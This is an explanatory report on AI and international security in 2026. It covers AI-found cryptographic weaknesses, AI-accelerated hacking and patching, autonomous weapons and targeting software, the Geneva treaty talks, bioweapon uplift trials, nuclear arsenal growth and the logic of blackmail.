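On 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so fixing them means replacing the algorithms. The companies say that the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms based on different mathematics, do not share the weaknesses, and that the public faces no immediate threat. They told the US government before announcing the findings.

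The National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had already urged the most sensitive US networks on 2 December to "immediately accelerate" their switch to the new standards, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026). Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's guidance the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). After a briefing from the Americans, the NCSC confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. It too saw no immediate threat. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had planned to take several more years to switch their own systems, now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

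The companies have not named the algorithms, published their methods or said exactly when they made the discoveries. According to Bloomingbit, the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance (*FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048*, December 2026). Outsiders also do not know how much easier the attacks have become, and a "weakness" does not always make a cipher practical to break. If a cipher takes 2^128 steps to break, a machine that does a billion billion steps a second would need about ten trillion years. An advance that cut the work to 2^100 steps would be a major mathematical result, but the machine would still need 40,000 years. If the advance cut the work to 2^70 steps, the machine would need 20 minutes.

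In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) took the companies' wording as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is near. This reading is reasonable, but organisations do not usually compress several years of work into a few months over a weakness they expect to stay theoretical, so the companies and agencies probably expect the attacks to improve.

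An intelligence service would value a weakness in a cryptographic algorithm more than almost any software flaw. Breaking into a computer leaves traces, but intercepting a message and decoding it elsewhere leaves none on the sender's machine. The service could also decode messages it had recorded years earlier, which the target could not protect by switching to a new algorithm. If the weakness affected digital signatures, the service could pass off its own software as a genuine update. These methods work best while the target does not suspect them. Britain read German Enigma traffic during the Second World War and kept this secret until the 1970s.

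The companies and the US government gave up much of that value by going public. Another government might have kept quiet. The companies warn that "American labs are not the only research labs". Two of them found weaknesses separately, so a third could probably do the same.

Willison (2026) quotes Green's remark in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the internet was already moving to post-quantum algorithms. Green made an exception for the case where AI undermines all the hard problems on which cryptography depends. The attack on HAWK shows that a new scheme designed to resist quantum computers can still turn out to be weak.

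### Whether defence keeps up

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. AISI spent two weeks using several frontier models to search a test version of its research platform. Its staff found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

Software vulnerabilities are being discovered much faster across the industry. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reports that more than 100,000 had been recorded by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4 per cent of recorded vulnerabilities, the same share as before, but the number they exploit has risen from fewer than 700 to roughly 1,400.

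Software makers have responded. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, October 2026) reports that Microsoft repaired more flaws in October than in any earlier full year. Smaller projects have fewer people to do the work. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) covers VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public list of flaws that AI had found. The list marked 217 flaws as fixed, or about 4 per cent, while maintainers had received reports of another 4,866. Some of those reports may be recent, but someone still has to check each one, write a repair and make sure it breaks nothing else, and users then have to install it.

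Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, September 2026). An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes the target's computers, but a hospital that lets an agent change its systems could lose access to patient records. Armed forces have an even harder time, because a ship's crew cannot rebuild a missile system's software during a patrol.

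Attacks have grown more slowly than these abilities. In September, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. By late November the NCSC had observed "a marked rise" in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using cheap open models to exploit familiar mistakes faster and on a larger scale, and none of the attacks exploited a new kind of weakness. These observations cover only attacks that victims noticed and reported, so they reveal little about what the best intelligence services are doing.

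After the Zero Energy test, the NCSC advised organisations to connect less equipment to the internet and to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Few organisations can work that fast. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and blames years of underinvestment in technology. In 2026, AI has been finding flaws faster than people can fix them, but in the longer run it could favour defence if developers use it to remove flaws before they release a program.

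### Patches and wonder weapons

A single software flaw is unlikely to be a decisive weapon. It works only against those who run that software, and each use could lead someone to notice the attack and repair the flaw, after which it no longer works.

A model that keeps finding new flaws gives its owner a more lasting advantage, because repairing the flaws it used last month does not stop it from finding others. The advantage lasts as long as the model is clearly better than the defender's, and so far such leads have lasted months. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones soon after Mythos Preview did, and open-weight models were about seven months behind. Pruet and colleagues list how quickly such advantages erode, and how AI affects the balance between offence and defence, among the main uncertainties about AI and international security.

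A few months could be long enough for a government that was ready to attack immediately. But it would need to be very sure of success, and the evidence from simulations falls far short of that. A model that succeeds only 80 per cent of the time would still match the result of twelve successes in twelve runs about once in every fourteen sets of twelve. Such a model would have about an 11 per cent chance of breaking into ten networks like Zero Energy at once, even if they were all as undefended as the original.

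AI hacking therefore looks more like the systemic shift on RAND's list than a wonder weapon, with break-ins becoming cheaper and more common and the best-organised states gaining the most. Code-breaking would not disarm anyone, but it could give a more lasting advantage. A government that could read a rival's messages for six months would learn which of the rival's threats were bluffs and where its forces were weak. It would keep that knowledge even if the rival then changed every algorithm it used.

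## Autonomous weapons and drone forces

Every drone has to be built, unlike a hacking program, which a company can copy in seconds. Militaries have flown armed drones for more than twenty years, usually with a person steering each one by radio. AI can do some or all of that person's job, which could let militaries use far more drones at once and put fewer of their own soldiers in danger.

### What autonomy changes

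A remotely piloted drone needs a pilot for as long as it flies. An army with 10,000 trained pilots can fly at most 10,000 drones at once, even if it has a million in storage. If software did the flying and each person supervised a hundred drones, the same 10,000 people could use the whole million. The limit would then be how many drones the country could build and replace. People would still have to transport, charge and arm the drones, but a country with few soldiers and a lot of industry could have a very large force.

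Piloted drones also depend on a radio link, which the enemy can jam. An autonomous drone can keep operating without one, although the enemy may still be able to disrupt its navigation or deceive its sensors. But if the drone loses contact, its commander cannot call it back, even after learning that the trucks it is targeting are full of refugees.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that remote-controlled weapons are limited by their need for operators and their vulnerability to jamming. Autonomy eases both limits, and it does not require superhuman intelligence. The software only has to fly the drone and recognise targets well enough for the drone's owner to accept its mistakes.

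### Weapons in use in 2026

Under US policy, a weapon is semi-autonomous, or "human in the loop", if it attacks only targets that a person has selected. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, this includes missiles that guide themselves to the target after launch. A drone is also semi-autonomous if its operator selects a tank and the drone then flies the last stretch by itself.

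Armies have used semi-autonomous weapons with AI in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). There is less evidence that they have used weapons that choose their own targets. In August, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots wrote in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that armies were now deploying such weapons, citing Ukraine as an example. By November, activists were describing a few uses of such drones in conflict zones but no widespread deployment, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists who want a treaty have reason to stress how far the technology has spread, so their admission that it is still rare is believable.

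Some of the technology is old, such as the loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then crashes into it. The Israeli Harpy, the main model in use until about 2015, searches for enemy radars without knowing their exact locations in advance. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of at least 24 models of loitering munition across 16 countries. Their targets have widened from radars to armoured vehicles and, according to the specifications of more than a dozen models, individual people. Distinguishing a person carrying a rifle from one carrying a shovel is much harder than identifying a radar, which emits a signal and has few civilians near it.

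Specifications describe what a manufacturer claims a weapon can do, but armies may not use it that way. Simmons-Edler and colleagues criticize governments and manufacturers for being vague about how these weapons choose targets and whether anyone has used the autonomous modes in combat. Investigators can seldom tell afterwards whether a person or a program chose the target, because the damage looks the same either way.

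The largest armed forces plan to go much further. China and Russia aim to begin automating their forces on a large scale between 2028 and 2030. In 2023 the United States announced Replicator, a programme to deploy thousands of drones within 18 to 24 months, but it had reportedly delivered only hundreds by the August 2025 deadline. In 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed a separate Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone projects under one four-star headquarters. It is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to a 30 November memo reported by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

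Congress must authorise a new unified command of this kind, although according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act. Vincent describes the project as an answer to technical and structural problems that have kept the US military from adopting cheap drones in large numbers. That fits Horowitz's argument that armies take much longer to adopt a technology than to obtain it.

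### AI that helps people choose targets

Software can also speed up killing without controlling any weapon. Targeting support programs search satellite images, intercepted calls and other intelligence, then suggest what to attack. A person decides whether to strike, and an ordinary aircraft or missile carries out the attack. Edwards (2026) distinguishes these systems from autonomous weapons in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. News reports on "AI warfare" often mix the two.

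General-purpose language models came into use for this work in 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that US forces had used Anthropic's Claude during the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but did not establish what the model had done. It later reported that the US command for the Middle East was using Claude in the war with Iran to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. Admiral Brad Cooper, the command's leader, said in March that AI tools were doing in seconds what had taken hours or days, and that people would always decide what to shoot and when. Anthropic allowed such uses but refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

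The value of a human decision depends on how long the person has to make it. If a program suggests 1,000 targets a day and ten officers split the review, working ten hours each, they have six minutes per target. With 10,000 targets, they have 36 seconds. In 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported, from interviews with intelligence officers, that some had spent about 20 seconds on each person a program had marked as a target in Gaza. The Israeli army replied that its analysts examine targets independently. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who cite Abraham's work, fear that "human in the loop" is coming to mean someone who presses a button with little idea of what the system is doing or why.

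Stop Killer Robots also says that reports have linked military AI to serious harm to civilians in American operations in Iran and Israeli operations in Gaza. Such links are hard to interpret, since planners may bomb the wrong building because a program misread an image, because the intelligence was out of date, or because they accepted a high risk to civilians. Only the military's own records could show the reason.

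### How large a swarm could be

Forecasts of drone forces go far beyond anything in Ukraine. MacAskill and Moorhouse include huge swarms of small drones among the weapons that a technology explosion could produce. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei imagines millions or even billions of armed drones, each controlled by its own AI and all coordinated by a more powerful one. He thinks such a swarm might be able to defeat any army and police a whole population.

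Ukraine's government reported that the country made about 2.2 million drones in 2024, most of them small and short-ranged. Reaching a billion a year would take about nine more doublings. That would take more than 22 years if production doubled every two and a half years, which is MacAskill and Moorhouse's more cautious estimate for automated factories, or about four and a half years if it doubled twice a year, as in their estimate for robots. Both figures assume an industrial explosion that has not begun.

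A drone's cost depends heavily on its range. A billion drones at $500 each would cost $500 billion, about half of annual US military spending. But a $500 drone can fly only a short distance, so someone has to carry it close to its target. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed aircraft that can fly 3,000 miles and costs between $2 million and $5 million, according to its manufacturer. A billion of these would cost more than fifteen times the world's annual economic output. A swarm that could attack anywhere would therefore require long-range drones to become thousands of times cheaper, or a large fleet of ships and aircraft to carry short-range ones. These carriers would be much easier to find and destroy than the drones.

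Amodei argues that AI research could make one country's drones far better than everyone else's, speed up their manufacture and protect them against electronic attack. His "unbeatable" swarm also requires that rivals have nothing similar. A rival with its own automated factories could build drones to shoot down the attacker's, and Ukraine already flies interceptor drones against Russian attacks. Military planners compare the cost of a weapon with the cost of destroying it, which they call the cost exchange. A defender who fires $1 million missiles at $500 drones will run out of money first, but one who uses $1,000 interceptors may not. According to Vincent, the new American command's official mission includes "winning the cost exchange."

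Any large industrial country at war could therefore plausibly field a swarm of millions of drones within years, mostly near its own front lines. A swarm of billions that nobody could resist would need very fast industrial growth, much cheaper long-range drones and a long lead over every rival. Amodei's scenario is much more plausible against a country with little industry, or against unarmed civilians, than against another great power.

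### Whether safer wars are more frequent

Sending soldiers to fight is politically risky because voters tend to turn against a war as casualties rise. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons would remove much of this risk for an aggressor. Leaders who expected none of their soldiers to die would have less reason to avoid starting a war, or to end it.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues make the same argument while assuming that autonomous weapons will obey the laws of war and kill no more civilians than human soldiers do, which they consider optimistic. Even then, they argue, wars could do more harm overall. If such weapons halved the deaths in each war but made wars three times as frequent, total deaths would rise by half. Better software would not solve this problem and could make it worse, because more capable machines can replace more soldiers.

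They expect that autonomous weapons could let a great power invade a much weaker country with less opposition at home. The weaker country, unable to kill the invader's soldiers, might retaliate with terrorism or assassination. Between equal powers, they expect more small clashes that could grow into larger wars. They also worry that with fewer soldiers and journalists present, a government could more easily hide war crimes from its own public.

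Remotely piloted drones offer a partial test, because they also keep the attacker's crews out of danger. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 563 American strikes, most of them by drones, in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia during Barack Obama's two terms as president, compared with 57 under George W. Bush. Drones had become better and more plentiful by then, and some strikes may have replaced riskier raids. But Obama probably would not have sent soldiers into these countries hundreds of times. In 2011 his administration also told Congress that the air campaign in Libya, which used both drones and crewed aircraft, did not amount to "hostilities" under the law that limits a president's power to wage war, partly because American forces faced so little danger.

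Once a clash has begun, however, drones can make it easier to stop. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg had national security professionals play through crises in which an opponent shot down either a crewed aircraft or a drone. Players were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft into danger, but they responded less aggressively when a drone was shot down. Similarly, after Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory attack minutes before it was due, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

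In *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* (2016), the political scientists Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann expected the drones of that time to have little effect on wars between states because they were slow and easy for modern air defences to shoot down. The war in Ukraine has shown that cheap drones in large numbers weaken that argument. Crewed aircraft can also allow a strong attacker to wage war with few losses. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 without losing anyone in combat.

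The record therefore supports the argument as it applies to limited strikes on opponents who cannot hit back, but gives much less reason to expect more frequent wars between major powers. Autonomous weapons could still go further than drones have, because aircraft can bomb a country but cannot occupy it. The United States fought in Afghanistan for twenty years with complete control of the air and still needed soldiers on the ground, more than 2,400 of whom died. Machines able to patrol streets and hold a city would remove the need to put soldiers at that risk. Ground robots are at an early stage, though Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that one, the Estonian-built THeMIS, is already in use in Ukraine.

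### Civilians and defenders

In a working paper of 4 November, quoted by Edwards, the United States argues that experience shows weapons with autonomous functions can "reduce the risks to civilians" compared with weapons that lack them. This is plausible. A frightened soldier may shoot before he has identified a target because waiting could get him killed, whereas an army can accept losing a machine that holds its fire until the target is identified. A weapon that can check its target at the last moment can also break off an attack that an unguided shell would complete.

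Human Rights Watch warned in a 2025 report, which Edwards also cites, that autonomous weapons could misidentify targets and leave nobody clearly responsible when an attack goes wrong. These risks grow as the weapons are used more. A weapon that misidentifies 1 target in 100 would make 10 mistakes in 1,000 attacks and 10,000 in a million. If the weapons all ran the same software, they could also all make the same mistake before anyone noticed, which a thousand soldiers would be unlikely to do.

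Neither side can settle the question with public data, because armies rarely publish how often their weapons attack the wrong target with and without autonomous functions under similar conditions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want governments to report in detail where they use autonomous weapons and with what results.

Autonomous weapons can also help the victims of aggression. Amodei, who fears drone swarms, writes that drones have been essential to Ukraine's defence and would probably be essential to Taiwan's. A small country that can build drones faster than it can train soldiers could deter an invasion by threatening heavy losses. This weakens the argument that autonomous weapons make war more attractive by sparing the aggressor's soldiers, because few are spared if the aggressor's robots cannot get past the defender's. The effect therefore depends on who has the weapons, and the danger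 is greatest when one side has many and the other has none.

### The American rules

American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's main rule on them is Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. Its stated purpose is to reduce the chance and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

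The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. The Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes a government paper from 2018 that calls "appropriate" "a flexible term". An officer could exercise judgment by deciding when and where to release a weapon that then finds its own targets. The directive also leaves out cyberweapons, mines and any system that is not itself a weapon. A language model that only suggests targets to an officer therefore seems to fall outside it, although the model's mistakes could kill as many people as an autonomous weapon's.

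These rules may soon change. A presidential memorandum discussed in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) ordered a review and update of the directive within 90 days. Congress could make part of the present policy harder to remove by putting it into law, since a defence secretary can rewrite a directive but not a law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require that commanders can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Because the bill would keep the flexible word "appropriate", it would still not guarantee that a person approves each attack.

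### The Geneva talks

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 for their seventh review conference. One proposal there was to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted such negotiations to begin by the end of the year.

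Supporters of a treaty argue that the existing laws of war were written for human decisions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Its working paper for the talks (ICRC, 2026) would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. They could not attack a farmhouse that soldiers were using as a shelter, because a machine would have to work out what the people inside were doing.

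The United States replied that existing law already covers these weapons, a position it had also taken in 2024. It proposed five more years of expert work on a non-binding text. According to Edwards, it argued that governments could update such a text more quickly as technology changed, and that a treaty would create separate rules for the countries that joined it. Russia also said existing law was enough, and raised procedural objections. Israel opposed a binding treaty too.

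The conference makes decisions by consensus, so any member can block one. Negotiations continued into the early hours of Saturday, 21 November. Løvold, whose group Lex International campaigns for a treaty, describes how the treaty's supporters gave up one phrase after another to win over Russia and the United States. Under the draft at about 2 a.m., states would still "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions.

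The final agreement gives a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument on autonomous weapons. Jurist reports that states will decide only after the drafting is finished whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Before the conference, Britain, France and Germany had proposed leaving the legal form open, but they had wanted formal negotiations. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the failure to agree on a clear mandate for binding rules.

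Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. According to Jurist, the 98 include states that were only open to negotiating one. The campaign also counts 130 countries in favour worldwide, more than the convention's entire membership. By either count, supporters far outnumber opponents, but the opponents include countries that make many of the weapons.

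Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the convention. Opponents of landmines did so in the 1990s, after the same consensus rule prevented a complete ban. They negotiated a separate treaty in 1997, and more than 160 countries eventually joined. The United States, Russia and China never did, and since 2025 several of Russia's neighbours have left because they want mines to defend their borders. A treaty on autonomous weapons could face the same pressure, since a country that fears invasion may value a drone force even more than mines.

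## Weapons of mass destruction and blackmail

A single nuclear weapon or contagious disease could kill a million people, while doing the same with drones would take an enormous fleet. So far, very few people have been able to make either a nuclear weapon or a disease that deadly. AI could increase the danger by letting more people obtain these weapons, helping states build many more of them, or making extortion easier. Researchers have tested parts of the claim about access in experiments, but the claims about arsenals and extortion rest on argument and the history of nuclear weapons.

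### Knowing how to build a weapon and building one

Mitre warned the US Senate that AGI could mentor nonexperts, but added that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not enough to build one. Doing so also takes equipment, money, secrecy and tacit knowledge, meaning skills learned by practice rather than by reading. Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, yet its attempts at biological attacks caused no known deaths. Mitre thought these barriers were falling, partly because AI agents can carry out some tasks as well as explain them.

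Amodei worries that AI will give people who want to kill on a large scale the ability to do so. The people who could make a biological weapon today usually have doctorates, good careers and a lot to lose, while those who want to kill strangers at random usually lack the skill and discipline. He fears that a model could guide them through making such a weapon over weeks or months, much as technical support staff help a customer fix a computer.

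AI could raise the risk of mass killing by giving more people the skill to carry it out, as some hypothetical numbers illustrate. If one person in a million wants to kill on a mass scale, there are about 8,000 such people in the world. If one person in 100,000 has the necessary skill, and skill is unrelated to motive, there is only about an 8 per cent chance that anyone has both. If AI gave the skill to one person in a hundred, about 80 people would have both.

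### Measuring uplift

Uplift is how much access to AI increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with using other available tools. A model that only repeats what a search engine would find provides no uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

To measure uplift, researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups. One group can use the internet, and the other can use the internet and AI. Both attempt the same harmless tasks, which require skills similar to those used in weapons development, and the researchers compare the groups' success rates. If 2 per cent succeed without AI and 6 per cent succeed with it, the uplift is threefold, although 94 per cent of the AI group still fail.

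AI helps novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), people with little biology experience had up to 13 hours to work on difficult problems. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. Experts had taken four of the tests without AI, and the novices with AI did better than them on three. The models often scored even higher when they worked alone, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. The study had only 57 participants, and they knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried.

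An AI model that answers laboratory questions well may not help novices do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial, which gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a demanding set of tasks. By then, METR (2026) notes, one OpenAI model had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

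So few people succeeded that the trial could have detected only a very large effect. Even if ten people with AI had succeeded, against five without it, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The actual result is compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

Other measurements from the trial suggest that AI helped a little. Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also did better at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, and the people with AI found it less helpful as the weeks passed.

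Some readers took the result as proof that tacit knowledge protects the public, while others thought the models of 2025 were simply not good enough. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was often wrong. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. Their better advice might give novices more uplift, but only another laboratory trial could show whether it does. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue more generally that inexperience in the laboratory is weak protection. Both articles come from SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent biological attacks and whose staff also helped with the study by Zhang and colleagues.

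Even a good trial differs from a real attack. The volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build in secret, but they worked alone and had only eight weeks. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effect. It recommends a new trial every six months, because companies release models faster than researchers can test them. It also recommends that researchers start designing trials to measure how much AI helps experts.

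Developers also run quicker trials in which people only write plans. *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports an average score of 0.27 for participants without AI and up to 0.68 for those using the model. Plans written with the model still averaged 4.3 critical failures, which suggests that most would not have worked. The average with an earlier model was 6.6.

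Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a planning trial that compared the company's new model with a rival, Kimi K3, instead of with the internet alone. The trial was too small for statistical significance and involved no laboratory work. Such a comparison measures marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what other models already make possible. Marginal risk can be low for every new model even as total risk rises, because each company compares its model with an increasingly capable rival.

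### How developers rate the risk

AI companies combine such trials with automated tests and expert opinion to decide what safeguards a model needs. In 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help someone cause serious harm. OpenAI then gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same rating.

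Anthropic uses two thresholds for how much a model can help people make weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had probably crossed it, but that with safeguards in place the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". The higher threshold is for models that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons.

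In June 2026, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 below the higher threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought the model could significantly help well-resourced groups if it had no safeguards. Anthropic also placed the next version, Mythos 5.1, below the higher threshold, with some uncertainty. It judged that a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, would give limited help to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons.

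These are companies' judgements of their own products, and they mostly concern what a model could do, which is easier to test than what an attacker would achieve with it. Amodei writes that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested AI was perhaps doubling or tripling the chance of success in several relevant areas. The range that Hong and colleagues found for a typical laboratory task includes a doubling but not a tripling.

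The head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned in October 2026 that AI could change the threat from biological weapons, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). The article also reports that the UK AI Security Institute had found models improving at biology questions but still struggling with some complete design tasks.

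### Whether anyone would try

Arnold and Mauroni (2026) complain in *Possible Is Not Plausible* that far-fetched scenarios have come to dominate policy on unconventional weapons. Uplift trials cannot resolve this complaint, because their volunteers attempt the task by design, while most violent people may never attempt anything similar.

Amodei thinks the best objection to his own argument is that a biological attack might infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and would take months of patience that most disturbed people do not have. He does not expect an attack as soon as one becomes widely possible. But he points out that the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were patient, and that even if the motive is very rare, it has to arise only once for an attack to happen.

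### Larger nuclear arsenals

MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the destructive power of the world's explosives grew ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s, because states invented and then mass-produced nuclear weapons. They argue that if an industrial explosion made the world's industry many times larger, nuclear arsenals could grow by a similar factor. States had about 12,000 nuclear warheads in early 2025, so a thousandfold increase would mean 12 million.

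They think a war with today's arsenals would probably not cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests, but that a war with far larger arsenals might. Many climate scientists believe today's arsenals are already large enough to cause one.

Industrial capacity has not been the main limit on nuclear arsenals for decades. The number of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000 in 2025, while the world economy more than doubled. The United States and the Soviet Union could already destroy each other many times over, so extra warheads cost money and added little. China roughly doubled its arsenal to about 600 warheads between 2020 and 2025 because its leaders decided they needed more.

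If AI improved a country's missile defences, its rivals could decide to build more warheads, and AI could also give them the means to do so. A country that wants to land 100 warheads on an enemy needs 200 if the enemy's defences stop half of them, and 1,000 if they stop 90 per cent.

A government that wanted a huge nuclear arsenal would still need nuclear material and specialised plants to process it, because ordinary factories cannot do that work. American law requires the country to be able to make 80 new warhead cores a year by 2030, but the National Nuclear Security Administration acknowledged years in advance that it would miss the deadline, despite the size of the American economy. Automated construction could get such plants built faster, though rivals would probably see large ones on satellite images.

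Treaties have also limited arsenals. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States sought agreements with the Soviet Union on the size of their arsenals, and treaties against nuclear testing and the spread of nuclear weapons (Hoover Institution, 2026). These limits last only as long as governments want them. New START capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 each, but its terms did not allow it to run beyond February 2026. A much larger industrial base would matter most after such limits ended, because a state could then complete in a few years a build-up that once took decades.

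### Blackmail

Someone who threatens to release a contagious disease is also threatening their own people, so a government that values its citizens' lives would struggle to make such a threat credible. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a group that cares little about its own survival would be more convincing, so technology that makes blackmail easier would help reckless and callous groups gain power over more responsible ones.

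Suppose a group threatens to kill a million people. If the target government thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the group will do it, the expected loss is 10,000 lives, and the government might concede a great deal to avoid it. If the government puts the chance at one in a million, the expected loss is one life. A group that seems reckless can therefore demand far more than one that doesn't, even if both have the same weapon.

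In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 200 military threats by states trying to change another state's behaviour. They found that nuclear-armed states were no more likely than others to get their way. One reason, they argue, is that using a nuclear weapon would have serious consequences for the state that used it, so opponents doubt the threat. Opponents would not have this reason to doubt a group that did not mind those consequences.

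A hidden group trying to blackmail a government with a weapon of mass destruction would first have to prove that it has the weapon. Anyone can send a threatening message, and AI makes it easy to write technically convincing ones. If only one in a thousand such threats were real, a government would have good reason to ignore most of them. A state can prove that it has nuclear weapons by testing one, but a hidden group would have to hand over a sample or stage a small attack. Either would give investigators evidence and let doctors start preparing a treatment.

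The government must also believe that paying will make it safer, which is one of Schelling's conditions for a threat to work. But a group could take the money, keep the weapon and return a month later with a larger demand. Recklessness makes this problem worse, since people willing to die to kill a million others might do so even after being paid. Ransomware criminals can promise more credibly, because they plainly want more money and can build a reputation for unlocking files after payment. The most convincing blackmailer might be a fanatic who wants a political concession and values it more than their own life.

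Finally, the group has to survive long enough to enjoy what it gains. Negotiations and payments give investigators chances to identify it, and few governments would shelter people whose weapon could also kill their own citizens. A reckless government, unlike a hidden group, can prove it has the weapon, negotiate for years and defend itself with an army. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument is therefore more convincing when applied to reckless rulers than to small cults.

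AI could also help more responsible governments make credible threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that it might let a country commit irrevocably to retaliating against an attack, even if doing so would cause the country great harm. A government could use the same method to make blackmail credible, or to commit never to pay a blackmailer.

### Biological defence

Better defences would reduce both the damage from an attack and what a blackmailer could demand. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports on a policy analysis that proposes nine layers of defence. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but it will not stop most state programmes, so other countries have to deter those.

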